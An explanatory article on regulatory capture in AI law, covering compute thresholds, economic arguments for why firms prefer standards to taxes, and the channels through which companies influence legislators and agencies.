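# Industry Influence on the Design of AI Regulation

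## The rules, the industry and what counts as capture

AI regulation is the body of law that governs how companies build, test and release AI systems. It specifies which companies are covered, requires them to run tests or publish documents, and assigns someone to check that they comply. Most of it does not charge companies for the activities it governs. Writing these rules takes technical knowledge that the regulated companies hold, so they help write them, and they have a stake in the result.

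Early on, a legislature has to decide who falls under the law. Several laws use training compute for this, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is that training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. By this estimate, a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

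The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. The threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is 10²⁶ FLOP. The model in the example falls between the two thresholds, so its developer has these extra duties under the EU law but none under the Californian one. New York's RAISE Act places safety and reporting duties on large developers of the most advanced models, and Illinois also has a law directed at such developers. Companies that train the most capable models are usually called frontier developers, but each law sets its own legal test for which companies it covers.

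A threshold like 10²⁵ looks technical, and moving it is an easy way to change which models a law covers without changing any of the law's duties. One policy expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described industry attempts to raise the European threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Whether such attempts count as "regulatory capture" depends on how the term is defined, and people define it in quite different ways.

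### Prices and other kinds of rule

A price instrument charges for a harmful activity. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) lists taxes, fees, tradable permits and bonds as price instruments and notes that they all let a firm decide, based on its costs, both how to meet the regulator's goal and how far to meet it. A factory that pays a tax on each ton of pollution can cut its emissions to nothing or keep polluting and pay. An AI version might charge developers for each unit of training compute.

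A non-price rule requires conduct, performance, testing or disclosure without charging for the activity itself. The line between price and non-price rules is less clear than it sounds, because a price also requires measurement. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) points out that someone still has to measure what a firm does to calculate its tax bill or check that it holds enough permits.

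Coglianese and Lazer sort the non-price rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A technology standard applies while the firm is acting and specifies which equipment it must use or which steps it must follow. A performance standard applies to the output and requires a certain result, which the firm can achieve however it likes. A duty to manage risk applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to study its own hazards and write its own rules for dealing with them.

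American meat inspection shows how this last kind works. Inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require each meat and poultry plant to list the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, and write down what it will do if a reading goes past the limit. The plant chooses the limits. Inspectors can read the plan, go through the records and take samples, but the plant does not need their approval before it starts.

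An AI safety framework has nearly the same structure. It is a company's own document that sets out which capabilities the company tests for, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it does when a model reaches a limit. A law that requires one imposes a duty to manage risk. The compute threshold also has a precedent in US workplace-safety rules for chemical plants, which regulators began to develop after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Those rules apply to firms that use more than a specified amount of listed chemicals. In both cases, the quantity that determines who must do the planning is only a proxy for the danger.

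Coglianese and Lazer expect duties to manage risk to work relatively well where firms differ a lot and the government finds it hard to monitor results. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI. The drawback they name is ambiguity about what good management is. This matters a good deal for industry influence, because someone has to decide what good management is, and the firm usually knows more than the inspector.

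An evaluation mandate, a legal duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, can fall into any of these categories depending on how the legislature drafts it. If the company picks the tests and decides what to do about the results, the mandate is a duty to manage risk. If the law prescribes the test procedure, the mandate works like a technology standard. It becomes a performance standard only if the law also sets a result that the model must achieve. Companies therefore have reason to care about the drafting even when the duty to test is settled.

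Disclosure duties require a company to publish or hand over information. In AI this includes model reports, which describe a model, its test results and its safeguards. Coglianese and Lazer would not count disclosure as a separate kind of rule. On their account, if the purpose is to inform the public, disclosure is the goal, and the government still has to choose between prescribing the format and prescribing the result. If the purpose is to make managers pay attention to a hazard, disclosure is a basic duty to manage risk. AI laws rely on disclosure so heavily that it is easier to treat it as a fourth kind, but it is still useful to ask what purpose a reporting rule serves, because a report can follow the required format and tell the public very little.

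### Stigler's claim and the wider definition

The suspicion that regulated companies end up running their own regulation is old. Its best-known statement is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then benefits from how the rules are designed and run. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US airline regulator, which had allowed no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

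Stigler's most detailed evidence concerned state weight limits on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and the railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations, which competed with the railroad, and 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one, which did not. Stigler compared limits across the states and found that they were looser where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railroads less), and where more of the highways had a good surface. Together these three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern is suggestive, but road surface is also a legitimate public reason for a weight limit, and Stigler described this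 part of his analysis as showing only a correspondence between rules and interests.

Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on it, but the idea has been associated with him ever since. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary listed five core weaknesses, the first being that its most famous line was an overstatement. Stigler did allow for exceptions, and gave the heavy tax on whiskey and playing cards as an example of a rule that plainly hurts the industry it applies to.

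Later writers kept the suspicion but widened the concept of capture. By the time Dal Bó (2006) surveyed the field in *Regulatory Capture*, economists were modelling officials who move between government and industry, lobbying that works by supplying information, and coercive pressure. Carpenter and Moss (2014) give the fullest definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They say capture has occurred when regulation, as written or as applied, is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

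This covers weak rules as well as strict ones. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get a rule, or its enforcement, made weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest calls for. They think most of the concern about capture in recent decades has been about this kind, which they say has little in common with the barriers to entry that worried Stigler. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, regulation still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, though by less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced entirely. A finding of capture is therefore not by itself a reason to deregulate.

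Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI still use "regulatory capture" in Stigler's sense, to mean incumbents supporting strict rules to block newcomers. Drawing on Carpenter and Dal Bó, they instead define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Influence alone therefore does not count as capture, nor does a bad policy that industry did not influence. The outcome can lie in a rule's content, its enforcement, or the institutions around it, such as an agency without enough money to do its job.

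### What a claim of capture has to show

Anyone who says that industry has captured an AI rule needs to define a standard for the public interest, identify an outcome that falls short of it, and show that industry influence caused the shortfall.

The standard is the hardest to agree on. Carpenter and Moss ask only that a critic state one clearly enough for others to show it wrong, and they leave open whether it should come from the settled will of democratic majorities or the calculations of welfare economics. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a more practical standard, the intent of the statute. This works well when an agency waters down what a legislature passed, but badly when companies have shaped the statute itself. In AI, many of the contested choices, including compute thresholds, are in the statute. A critic of those choices needs a standard from outside the law, and people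 disagree about what AI law is for. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals.

To show that a rule's outcome reflects capture, a critic has to say what rule would have served the public and what counts as a gain for industry. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese imagines an industry that lobbies a rule's costs down from tens of billions of dollars to billions. The industry is better off than if it had stayed silent, but worse off than with no rule. The lobbying may also have improved the rule for the public, if the first draft's costs were far out of proportion to its benefits.

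Most accusations of capture fail to establish causation. Lobbying leaves records, but influence, as Coglianese says, is a comparison with what would have happened without lobbying, which nobody can observe. Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) is largely a warning against the common shortcut of inferring capture because a company wanted a rule, the rule passed, and the company gained. Decades of studies have found that regulators' decisions match industry's wishes, but few of those studies could rule out other explanations. The regulator may have been giving reasonable weight to facts about the firms, or the public and the industry may have wanted the same thing on that point.

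Carpenter and Moss give an example that applies easily to AI. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a US limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but a rule can also last because American institutions make any rule hard to change, or because the public likes it. Carpenter and Moss think the airline board that Stigler cited is probably the closest thing to a proven American case of capture, but that even this case does not clearly meet the requirement to show industry's intent and action.

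They concede that such a strict standard will miss some real capture. This is a serious drawback, since companies seldom publish their reasons for wanting a rule. They accept it because they think false diagnoses of capture are far more common. That is plausible for public debate, but less obviously so for technical decisions that few outsiders follow.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a legislature orders an agency to set a compute threshold low enough to cover every model that government testers find capable of seriously helping weapon-makers. The testers find eight such models, all above 10²⁵ FLOP and four of them below 10²⁶. The agency first proposes a threshold of 10²⁵. A developer that owns two of the four smaller models then submits a study in which it claims that no model below 10²⁶ has the capability. The agency raises the threshold to 10²⁶ and gives the study as its only reason.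 Two years later, the agency reviews the threshold and keeps it at 10²⁶, again relying on the developer's figures. Court documents later show that the developer's own tests had found the capability in both its models, and that its staff wrote the study to keep those models outside the law.

This case counts as capture. The statute sets the standard, and four dangerous models have escaped the rule. The agency's draft is good evidence of what it would have done if left alone, and its stated reason can be traced directly to the developer. The court documents show the intent that Carpenter and Moss require, and the second decision meets their condition that the pattern repeat. The capture is weak because the law still covers the other four models.

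In another version of this case, the statute, the developer and the final threshold of 10²⁶ are the same, but the testers find the capability only in models above 10²⁶. The agency's staff had settled on that number before the developer filed anything, and two consumer groups had also asked for it. The developer lobbied hard, got exactly what it wanted and saved a great deal of money, but this was not capture, because no dangerous model escaped regulation and the lobbying changed nothing. If the agency had instead started at 10²⁵ and the developer had used sound data to persuade it to move to 10²⁶, the lobbying would have influenced the rule, but that would still not have been capture.

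The same test applies to strict rules. If the developer had lobbied for a costly licence for every model above 10²⁴ FLOP, knowing that the smaller models posed no such danger and that its rivals could not afford the fee, a critic would still need a standard that the licence fails and a record showing that the agency adopted the licence because of the developer.

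## Why an industry may prefer a standard to a tax

A developer that lobbies for a costly licence will have to pay for it too, so it must expect to gain more than it pays. In the 1970s, economists studying pollution policy described how that can happen. Most economists recommended taxes as the cheapest way to reduce pollution, yet governments kept writing standards. In a 1975 American Economic Review article, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that regulated firms do better under standards than under taxes, and that politicians respond to what those firms want.

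### Who keeps the money

Suppose ten identical firms make a product at a cost of 20 a unit, and every unit causes the same amount of pollution. Buyers will pay a price of P = 120 − Q, where Q is the total quantity on sale. Competition drives the price down to 20. Buyers then take 100 units, and no firm makes a profit beyond the normal return on investment that the unit cost includes. The regulator decides to cut pollution by a fifth, which means cutting output to 80 units.

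The regulator could do this with a quota of 8 units per firm. With only 80 units on sale, the price rises to 40. Every unit sells for 20 more than it costs to make, so the ten firms together earn 20 × 80 = 1,600, or 160 each. The regulator could instead charge a tax of 20 per unit. A unit then costs 40 including the tax, so the price is again 40 and buyers still take 80 units. Pollution falls by the same amount, but the 1,600 goes to the treasury and the firms earn nothing.

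The quota restricts output as a cartel would. Each firm would like the others to produce less but cannot make them, and the regulator now does it for free. In this example the firms would even welcome a tighter limit, because their joint profit, (100 − Q) × Q, rises as output falls until it peaks at 2,500 when output is 50. In Buchanan and Tullock's own model, which has more complicated costs, a severe enough limit causes losses. Even then, firms would prefer the standard to a tax because a tax adds a new cost, as Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) point out in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*.

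The example also assumes that firms can pollute less only by producing less, but real firms can install cleaner equipment. *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (Maloney and McCormick, 1982) gives conditions under which a standard still raises profits when firms have that option. One is that compliance adds more to average costs at high output than at low output, so firms still have a reason to limit production.

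The profit lasts only while newcomers stay out. Suppose the regulator gives every entrant a quota of 8 units on the same terms. With an eleventh firm, output rises to 88, the price falls to 32 and each firm's profit drops from 160 to 96. With a twelfth, the price falls to 24 and each firm's profit to 32. A thirteenth firm takes the total quota to 104, more than buyers want even at a price of 20, so both the profit and the pollution cut disappear.

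The regulator could instead hold the total at 80 and divide it among more firms. The price then stays at 40, but the incumbents' shares shrink. If each firm has to spend 40 a year on paperwork to hold a quota, new firms enter until there are 40 in the market. Each then earns 40 from its two units and spends it all on paperwork, so paperwork costs equal the industry's entire profit of 1,600. Firms that want to keep the profit therefore need the regulator to limit entry as well as output.

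Gary Yohe objected in a published comment that Buchanan and Tullock's quota was not economically equivalent to their tax. He argued that this difference explained the firms' preference for the quota, and that the preference disappears when the quota is equivalent. One way to make the quota in the example equivalent is for the regulator to sell the 80 units. Firms will bid up to 20 for each, and the treasury will collect 1,600, as it does under the tax. Fullerton (2001), in *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, similarly argues that a government can design eight types of policy, including taxes, permits and legal liability, to be equally efficient while the gains go to different people.

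This correction to the economics is fair, but it weakens the political argument less, because firms can lobby over this detail. Keohane and colleagues report that when American governments have used tradable permits, they have nearly always given them free to existing polluters. The sulphur dioxide programme that Congress created in 1990 auctioned less than 3% of its permits.

Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters’ Profits and Political Response*, found a mistake in another part of the 1975 article, where people rather than firms cause the nuisance and choose how to limit it. Suppose two neighbours each burn 10 loads of wood, and a tax would bring one down to 4 loads and the other to 8. Buchanan and Tullock thought one of them could prefer a flat limit of 6 loads each. But if the neighbours share the tax revenue equally, each gets back the tax on 6 loads. The neighbour who burns 4 loads in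 effect sells two loads, at the tax rate, to the one who burns 8. Both gain, so both prefer the tax to the limit.

Main and Baird add that the preference for the tax weakens if people value the returned money at less than they paid in. An industry that gets none of the money back is the extreme case, so their correction does not undermine the argument about firms.

### What firms want from a rule

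Keohane and colleagues treat regulation as a political market, in which firms, unions and campaigners demand particular kinds of rules and legislators supply them. They attribute firms' demand to a lower total cost for the industry, profits protected by barriers to entry, and differences in cost between firms.

An industry may prefer a standard to a tax because the standard costs it less, even if no one profits from the rule. Economists favour taxes and tradable permits because these keep the total cost to society low, but an industry cares about its own costs. For example, a factory that emits 100 tons of a pollutant might be able to cut 40 of them for $400. Under a standard that requires this cut, it would pay $400 and nothing for the other 60 tons. Under a tax of $15 a ton, it would pay $400 for the same cut plus $900 in tax on the remaining 60 tons. Keohane and colleagues describe private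 industry's opposition to pollution taxes as virtually unanimous, and they expect industry to like standards and free permits best.

Barriers to entry help explain why American environmental law has usually set far stricter standards for new plants than for old ones. Some gap makes sense, because new plants can control their pollution more cheaply. But a large gap gives owners a reason to keep old, dirty plants running, and may make pollution worse. For firms that already own plants, the gap makes the profit last. The ten firms in the example would keep their 1,600 if a special rule raised newcomers' unit cost by 20.

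Like existing firms, unions had a reason to want the gap, because they had jobs at old plants to protect. Members of Congress from northern cities also supported rules that discouraged factories from moving south and west. The pattern is therefore consistent with the theory that industry demanded the gap, but also with other theories.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can also gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Leone and Jackson (1981), in *The Political Economy of Federal Regulatory Activity*, illustrate this with a hypothetical regulation that raises the price of a product by $2 a unit. Plants with 60% of the industry's capacity can comply for $1 a unit or less, while plants with 10% face costs above $5 a unit. Plants with close to three quarters of capacity then earn more from the higher price than they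 spend on compliance. The price depends on the costs of the plants that are only just worth running, so the other firms gain most when the rule raises those plants' costs the most.

Keohane and colleagues give several cases in which an industry split along these lines. In the 1980s, large American refineries that could cheaply reduce the lead in petrol supported tradable lead permits, while small refineries went to court to stop or delay them. DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries, the largest makers of ozone-damaging CFCs, supported a ban on them and were also best able to develop substitutes.

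In 1986 the US aviation regulator decided to make take-off and landing slots at four busy airports tradable. The large airlines wanted to keep the slots they already held. Newer airlines such as People Express, which had few, called for an auction or a lottery. Companies do, then, sometimes ask for a price instrument such as an auction, at least when the regulator would otherwise give their rivals something valuable for free.

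A company that wants to burden its rivals does better with an ally who has a more respectable argument. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) named this kind of alliance after two groups that supported American laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut legal competitors for a day. Yandle developed the idea after reviewing proposed regulations as a government economist. He had expected industry to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but found that some companies were afraid he would succeed.

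The two groups can agree on a rule and still want different things from it. In a later essay, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle points out that Baptists might support a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not. Bootleggers need a law that stops legal sales without reducing demand, so they pay attention to details that matter less to Baptists.

His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required all new coal-fired power plants, even those burning low-sulphur coal, to install scrubbers, costly devices that remove sulphur from exhaust gas. Western low-sulphur coal lost much of its advantage as a result. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal celebrated, and so did most environmental groups. The coal industry's trade association had members on both sides and, as Keohane and colleagues note, stayed out of the debate.

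Another of Yandle's examples is weaker because it shows that a company profited from restrictions, but not that it brought them about. In the early 1990s, logging restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl applied to 320,000 acres belonging to the timber company Weyerhaeuser, but they also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's earnings for one quarter rose 81% to $86.6 million.

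Yandle remarks that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere once someone has explained the theory. Most rules that help the public probably also help some company, so treating every such alliance as capture would be the shortcut Carpenter warns against.

### Tests on cotton dust and paper mills

Maloney and McCormick used share prices to test the claim about profits. If investors expect a rule to raise the profits of the firms it covers, those firms' shares should rise when the rule is announced. One of their two cases was the federal limit on cotton dust, the same rule that large textile firms later stopped trying to change. They found that the limit raised the market value of cotton producers.

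Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, examined share prices around the major events in the same rule's development and reached the opposite conclusion. No single event had a significant effect on textile firms' shares. Taken together, the events suggested that investors expected the rule to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected, and larger firms had no advantage. Keohane and colleagues call this the more comprehensive study. Even a clear result would have shown only what investors expected, not whether firms had lobbied for the rule.

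Leone and Jackson studied the 1972 amendments to the main US law on water pollution, sorting 420 members of the House of Representatives by how strict a law each had voted for. They estimated how paper mills in a member's district affected that position, allowing for the member's party and age and for local demand for clean water. If mills sought a competitive advantage and their representatives went along, members whose local mills faced low compliance costs should have been noticeably more supportive of the law.

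Members opposed rules that affected local mills, including mills that might have gained on their competitors. In a district with the most paper-making capacity, having mills with average compliance costs lowered a member's estimated support for regulation by 1.30 points, slightly more than the distance between two of the amendments on Leone and Jackson's scale. A cost difference of $10 a ton, the largest between districts, changed support by only 0.20 points.

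This is evidence against the idea that companies wanted to raise their rivals' costs, but it isn't decisive. Congress had left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set the pollution limits, so members may not have known which mills would face high costs. The votes are also an indirect measure of what the companies wanted.

Leone and Jackson estimated how the EPA's limits would affect 64 tissue paper mills. Compliance with the limits for 1977 cost between $1.85 and $82.82 a ton. Seventeen mills moved to a better position in the industry's cost ranking and 26 to a worse one, mostly by small amounts. One tiny mill went from the 43rd percentile of costs to the 90th.

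At first, the stricter limits planned for 1983 would hurt nearly every existing mill, because compliance would cost about $12 a ton on average and the price of tissue would rise by only about $3. In the long run the effect would reverse, because new mills would also have to meet the limits, adding $10 to $15 a ton to the price they need to be worth building. Companies would build fewer of them, and the price would settle about $10 higher than it otherwise would. Leone and Jackson call this a price umbrella over the existing mills, and it arises even though the rule is no stricter for new mills than for old ones. Whether a particular mill comes out ahead depends on how soon the higher prices arrive.

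Some evidence also suggests that the industry lobbied in the other direction. A representative of a paper trade association told Leone and Jackson that it aimed to "flatten our curve", meaning to make compliance costs more equal across mills. The EPA's revisions had that effect. Between its 1975 and 1976 proposals, costs fell by $5.93 a ton for the highest-cost tissue mills and by $0.11 for the lowest-cost ones. Leone and Jackson could not tell whether the EPA was trying to spread the costs more evenly or just to make the rule more efficient. But a trade association has to keep its members together, so it is poorly suited to raising the costs of some of them.

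Keohane and colleagues admit that the theories they survey, however compelling, "have yet to be empirically verified". As of 1997, almost no one had tested them directly, for example by comparing what firms spend on lobbying with what they stand to gain. Keohane and colleagues also concede that firms' demand for particular policies does not explain why standards have been more common than tradable permits given out for free, since such permits could protect incumbents' profits equally well.

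Legislators have their own reasons to favor standards, which are familiar and hide the cost of regulation in the prices that consumers pay. Environmental groups also objected to taxes and permits, which they portrayed as "licenses to pollute". Congress might therefore have chosen standards even without pressure from industry.

A tax does not end lobbying either. Finkelshtain and Kislev (1995), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, compare taxes and quotas when interest groups can influence both, and find that the advantage of taxes shrinks as the number of organised producers in the industry grows.

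### A fixed cost in AI

These studies are about pollution, dust and timber, but the effect of a fixed cost is easy to work out for AI. Suppose a law requires every developer of advanced models, whatever its size, to spend $10 million a year on tests, audits and reports. Three developers would spend $30 million in total. The last column of the table shows what each would pay if the government instead raised that $30 million through a tax proportional to revenue.

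| Annual revenue | Fixed compliance cost | Cost as a share of revenue | Bill under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $10 million | 0.02% | about $29.7 million |
| $500 million | $10 million | 2% | about $300,000 |
| $50 million | $10 million | 20% | about $30,000 |

The largest developer pays about a third as much under the testing law as under the tax, so it has a reason to prefer the law even if it doesn't want to hurt anyone. A tax on training compute would have a similar effect if compute rose in line with revenue, which it may not. The testing law's advantage to the developer would be smaller if compliance costs grew with the number of models a company releases.

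It is harder to tell whether the largest developer would prefer the law to no law at all. The law does not cap output as the quota did, so any gain has to come from rivals raising their prices, shutting down or never starting. The developer benefits only if this brings it more than $10 million a year in extra profit. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, so the motive is plausible. But the developer gains nothing from driving the $50 million company out of business if that company was not taking any of its customers.

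An exemption for small firms weakens the argument. Suppose the law applies only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, as parts of some AI laws do. The $50 million company now pays nothing while the largest still pays $10 million, so the law raises the incumbent's costs but not the newcomer's. American pollution law did the reverse by holding new plants to stricter standards than existing ones.

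The exemption leaves a barrier to growth. A developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $500 million takes on a new cost equal to 2% of its revenue. If its profit margin is 10%, that is a fifth of its profit. It might delay growing or sell itself to a company that already pays. Keohane and colleagues point out that barriers to entry usually also hold back the expansion of existing firms, and a leading company probably worries more about the mid-sized developer.

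The law's definition of a small firm also matters. If the law exempts developers based on training compute alone, a new company that trains one very large model has to pay the full $10 million, even if it has hardly any revenue.

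## How companies reach the people who write the rules

A company that wants a law to exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue has to persuade the people who set that threshold. In the United States, these are usually legislators and their staff, who write the statute, and often also an agency, which turns the statute into detailed rules. The agency publishes a proposed rule and invites written comments from anyone. It has to consider those comments before it issues the final rule, and the White House budget office reviews many rules during this process.

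Companies can offer something useful at each step, such as an account of the problem, draft wording, data or trained staff. Most of the systematic evidence about what they get in return comes from American agencies, and much of it from the EPA. Legislators, who decide much of AI law themselves, don't have to keep the kind of public file that agencies keep. Researchers therefore learn about influence on AI law mostly from interviews, news reports and the comments that agencies have collected.

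### Before there is a draft

A company can start by influencing what legislators think the problem is. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach compares these hearings with earlier ones on privacy, citing Waldman's 2021 study of more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. Industry executives at those hearings always described privacy as people's control over what they disclose. A legislator who accepts that description will probably write a law about consent forms that lets companies keep collecting as much data as before.

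The people Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 described similar efforts in AI. Companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. They drew attention to text and image generation, and away from police and military uses. A former congressional staffer said that companies also like to shift the debate to technical details. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more of the relevant statistics and can always produce new ones.

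Companies can also supply a rule's wording. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) retells how a corporate official spent nine months turning the company's own design and operating practices into a draft regulation. The company gave the EPA the 300-page document, which included technical data and links to the statute, before the agency had really started work. The official thought it had "a tremendous impact", but may have been biased after spending so long on it. A lawyer quoted in the same article said the tactic is appealing because whatever the agency keeps from the draft still reflects the company's thinking.

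AI companies can also influence regulation by publishing their own practices. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and several developers made voluntary commitments to the White House that year. Some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that such documents set the agenda for regulation. A legislator who wants to require safety frameworks then has a ready example, written by a company that will have to comply. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful, and a tested practice may well be a better starting point than none.

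Wagner and colleagues also tried to measure this early contact. They had law students code the contacts that the EPA had logged for 90 rules, issued between 1994 and 2009, on toxic air pollution from industry. Before publishing a proposal, the agency had on average 84 informal contacts per rule with industry, such as meetings, calls and letters, compared with nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. The article reports that industry had at least 170 times as many informal contacts as public interest groups, but these averages give a ratio of 120.

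Another 86 communications per rule, about half of the contact with industry, came from the EPA's own formal requests for information. Wagner and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the gap, because public interest groups don't receive those requests and may not know that work on a rule has begun. These groups also have less money and technical knowledge, and they get little credit for improving a draft the public hasn't seen.

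The EPA did not have to log early contacts, so the counts are incomplete, although former employees said the agency logged contacts regardless of who made them. Wagner and colleagues chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting the usual kinds of capture, which makes the imbalance more striking.

To get closer to measuring influence rather than just contact, Wagner and colleagues coded whether each significant change between a rule's proposed and final versions weakened or strengthened it. Rules that drew more comments from industry also had more weakening changes. But the EPA seldom named the commenter behind a change, so the researchers assumed that every weakening change came from industry. They also counted trivial edits as much as major ones. The correlation may partly reflect bad drafting, since a badly drafted proposal would probably attract both more complaints and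 more corrections.

Early lobbying can also stop an agency from proposing a rule at all. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee 2012) distinguishes between private conversations meant to shape a proposal and those meant to keep the subject off the agency's agenda. When the second kind works, researchers have no proposed rule to study.

### Comments and the final text

The comment period is easier to study, because agencies publish most of what they receive. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, while other commenters did not. Businesses' influence grew as their share of the comments rose. Earlier studies had found little sign of this bias.

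Part of the explanation may be that often nobody else comments. Many rulemakings attract no comments from individuals or from groups representing the public (Rossi and Stack, 2023), and when such groups do send detailed comments, industry's often dwarf them.

Other studies suggest that agencies are harder to influence. *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, looked at rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer language succeeded more than half the time, but requests for substantive changes succeeded significantly less often.

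*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 study in which Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court while they keep control of the policy. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests sent massive comments, apparently to fill the record with material for later lawsuits.

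Love's result is a good reason not to treat a mention in the final rule as proof of influence. It is weaker evidence that companies lack influence, because comparing the proposed and final rules misses anything that happened before the proposal. Suppose a developer persuades agency staff to propose a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. During the comment period, the developer writes in support of the proposal, while a consumer group asks for 10²⁵. The agency answers both comments and changes nothing. A researcher comparing the two versions would conclude that neither commenter had any effect, even though the developer had persuaded staff to propose the threshold in the first place.

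Companies can also lobby the White House budget office when it reviews a rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the rule. A change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Lobbying may not have caused the changes, since businesses may have concentrated on rules that the White House already disliked. The study covers far more rules than Yackee and Yackee's study of comments, and its findings point in the same direction.

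### Information capture and cultural capture

Many of these methods are forms of information capture, in which a company gains influence by controlling the information policymakers rely on. It can give an agency more technical material than its staff can assess, or it can withhold information. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues gave the example of GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed less than it had about earlier models, at a time when companies normally released more. An official who wanted to base a compute threshold on GPT-4 would have had to ask OpenAI for the model's compute figure or trust an outsider's estimate.

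Companies can have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including competition and the risk of misuse. Withholding information becomes regulatory capture only if it leads to a rule that harms the public interest. A company may also share information selectively, for instance by giving policymakers its best examples of responsible use.

Cultural capture works through officials' assumptions and loyalties, without requiring pressure or false information. An official comes to see the problem as people in the industry do, perhaps because of a shared background or admiration for the people who run the companies. An employee of a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that some elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another expert described executives who dismiss outside critics as old and out of date and say that people who build AI understand it too well to fear it. An official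 who believes this will give less weight to a warning from a university than to reassurance from a company, whatever the evidence behind each.

It's hard to prove that regulators have come to identify with an industry, because an official who agrees with a company may simply have heard a good argument. None of the experts thought this had happened with the AI industry, though some researchers believe it happened with financial regulators and banks.

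### Staff and money

People who move between government and industry, through what is called the revolving door, bring information and contacts with them. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, joined the French AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. In the United States, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The aide may have had nothing to do with that, since Microsoft was an obvious company to invite.

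A company that hires a former official may also gain expertise. A former congressional staffer described a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent people who had worked for the government on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited their employer, and it takes another expert to tell the two apart.

Some experts did not consider the revolving door a major issue in AI in early 2024. Others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret, because the officials who write the first rules would be valuable to the companies that have to follow them. Research on American agencies doesn't settle the question. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) write that scholars have yet to account for how insider expertise affects agency rulemaking, where most lobbying takes place.

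Companies also pay for staff inside government, where some posts have no public funding. Politico reported in 2023 that companies including Google and Microsoft were funding congressional staff who worked on AI. Staff with technical training help Congress avoid mistakes. A former staffer thought that they also sometimes make the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely, which could be helpful or harmful depending on whether those rules were any good.

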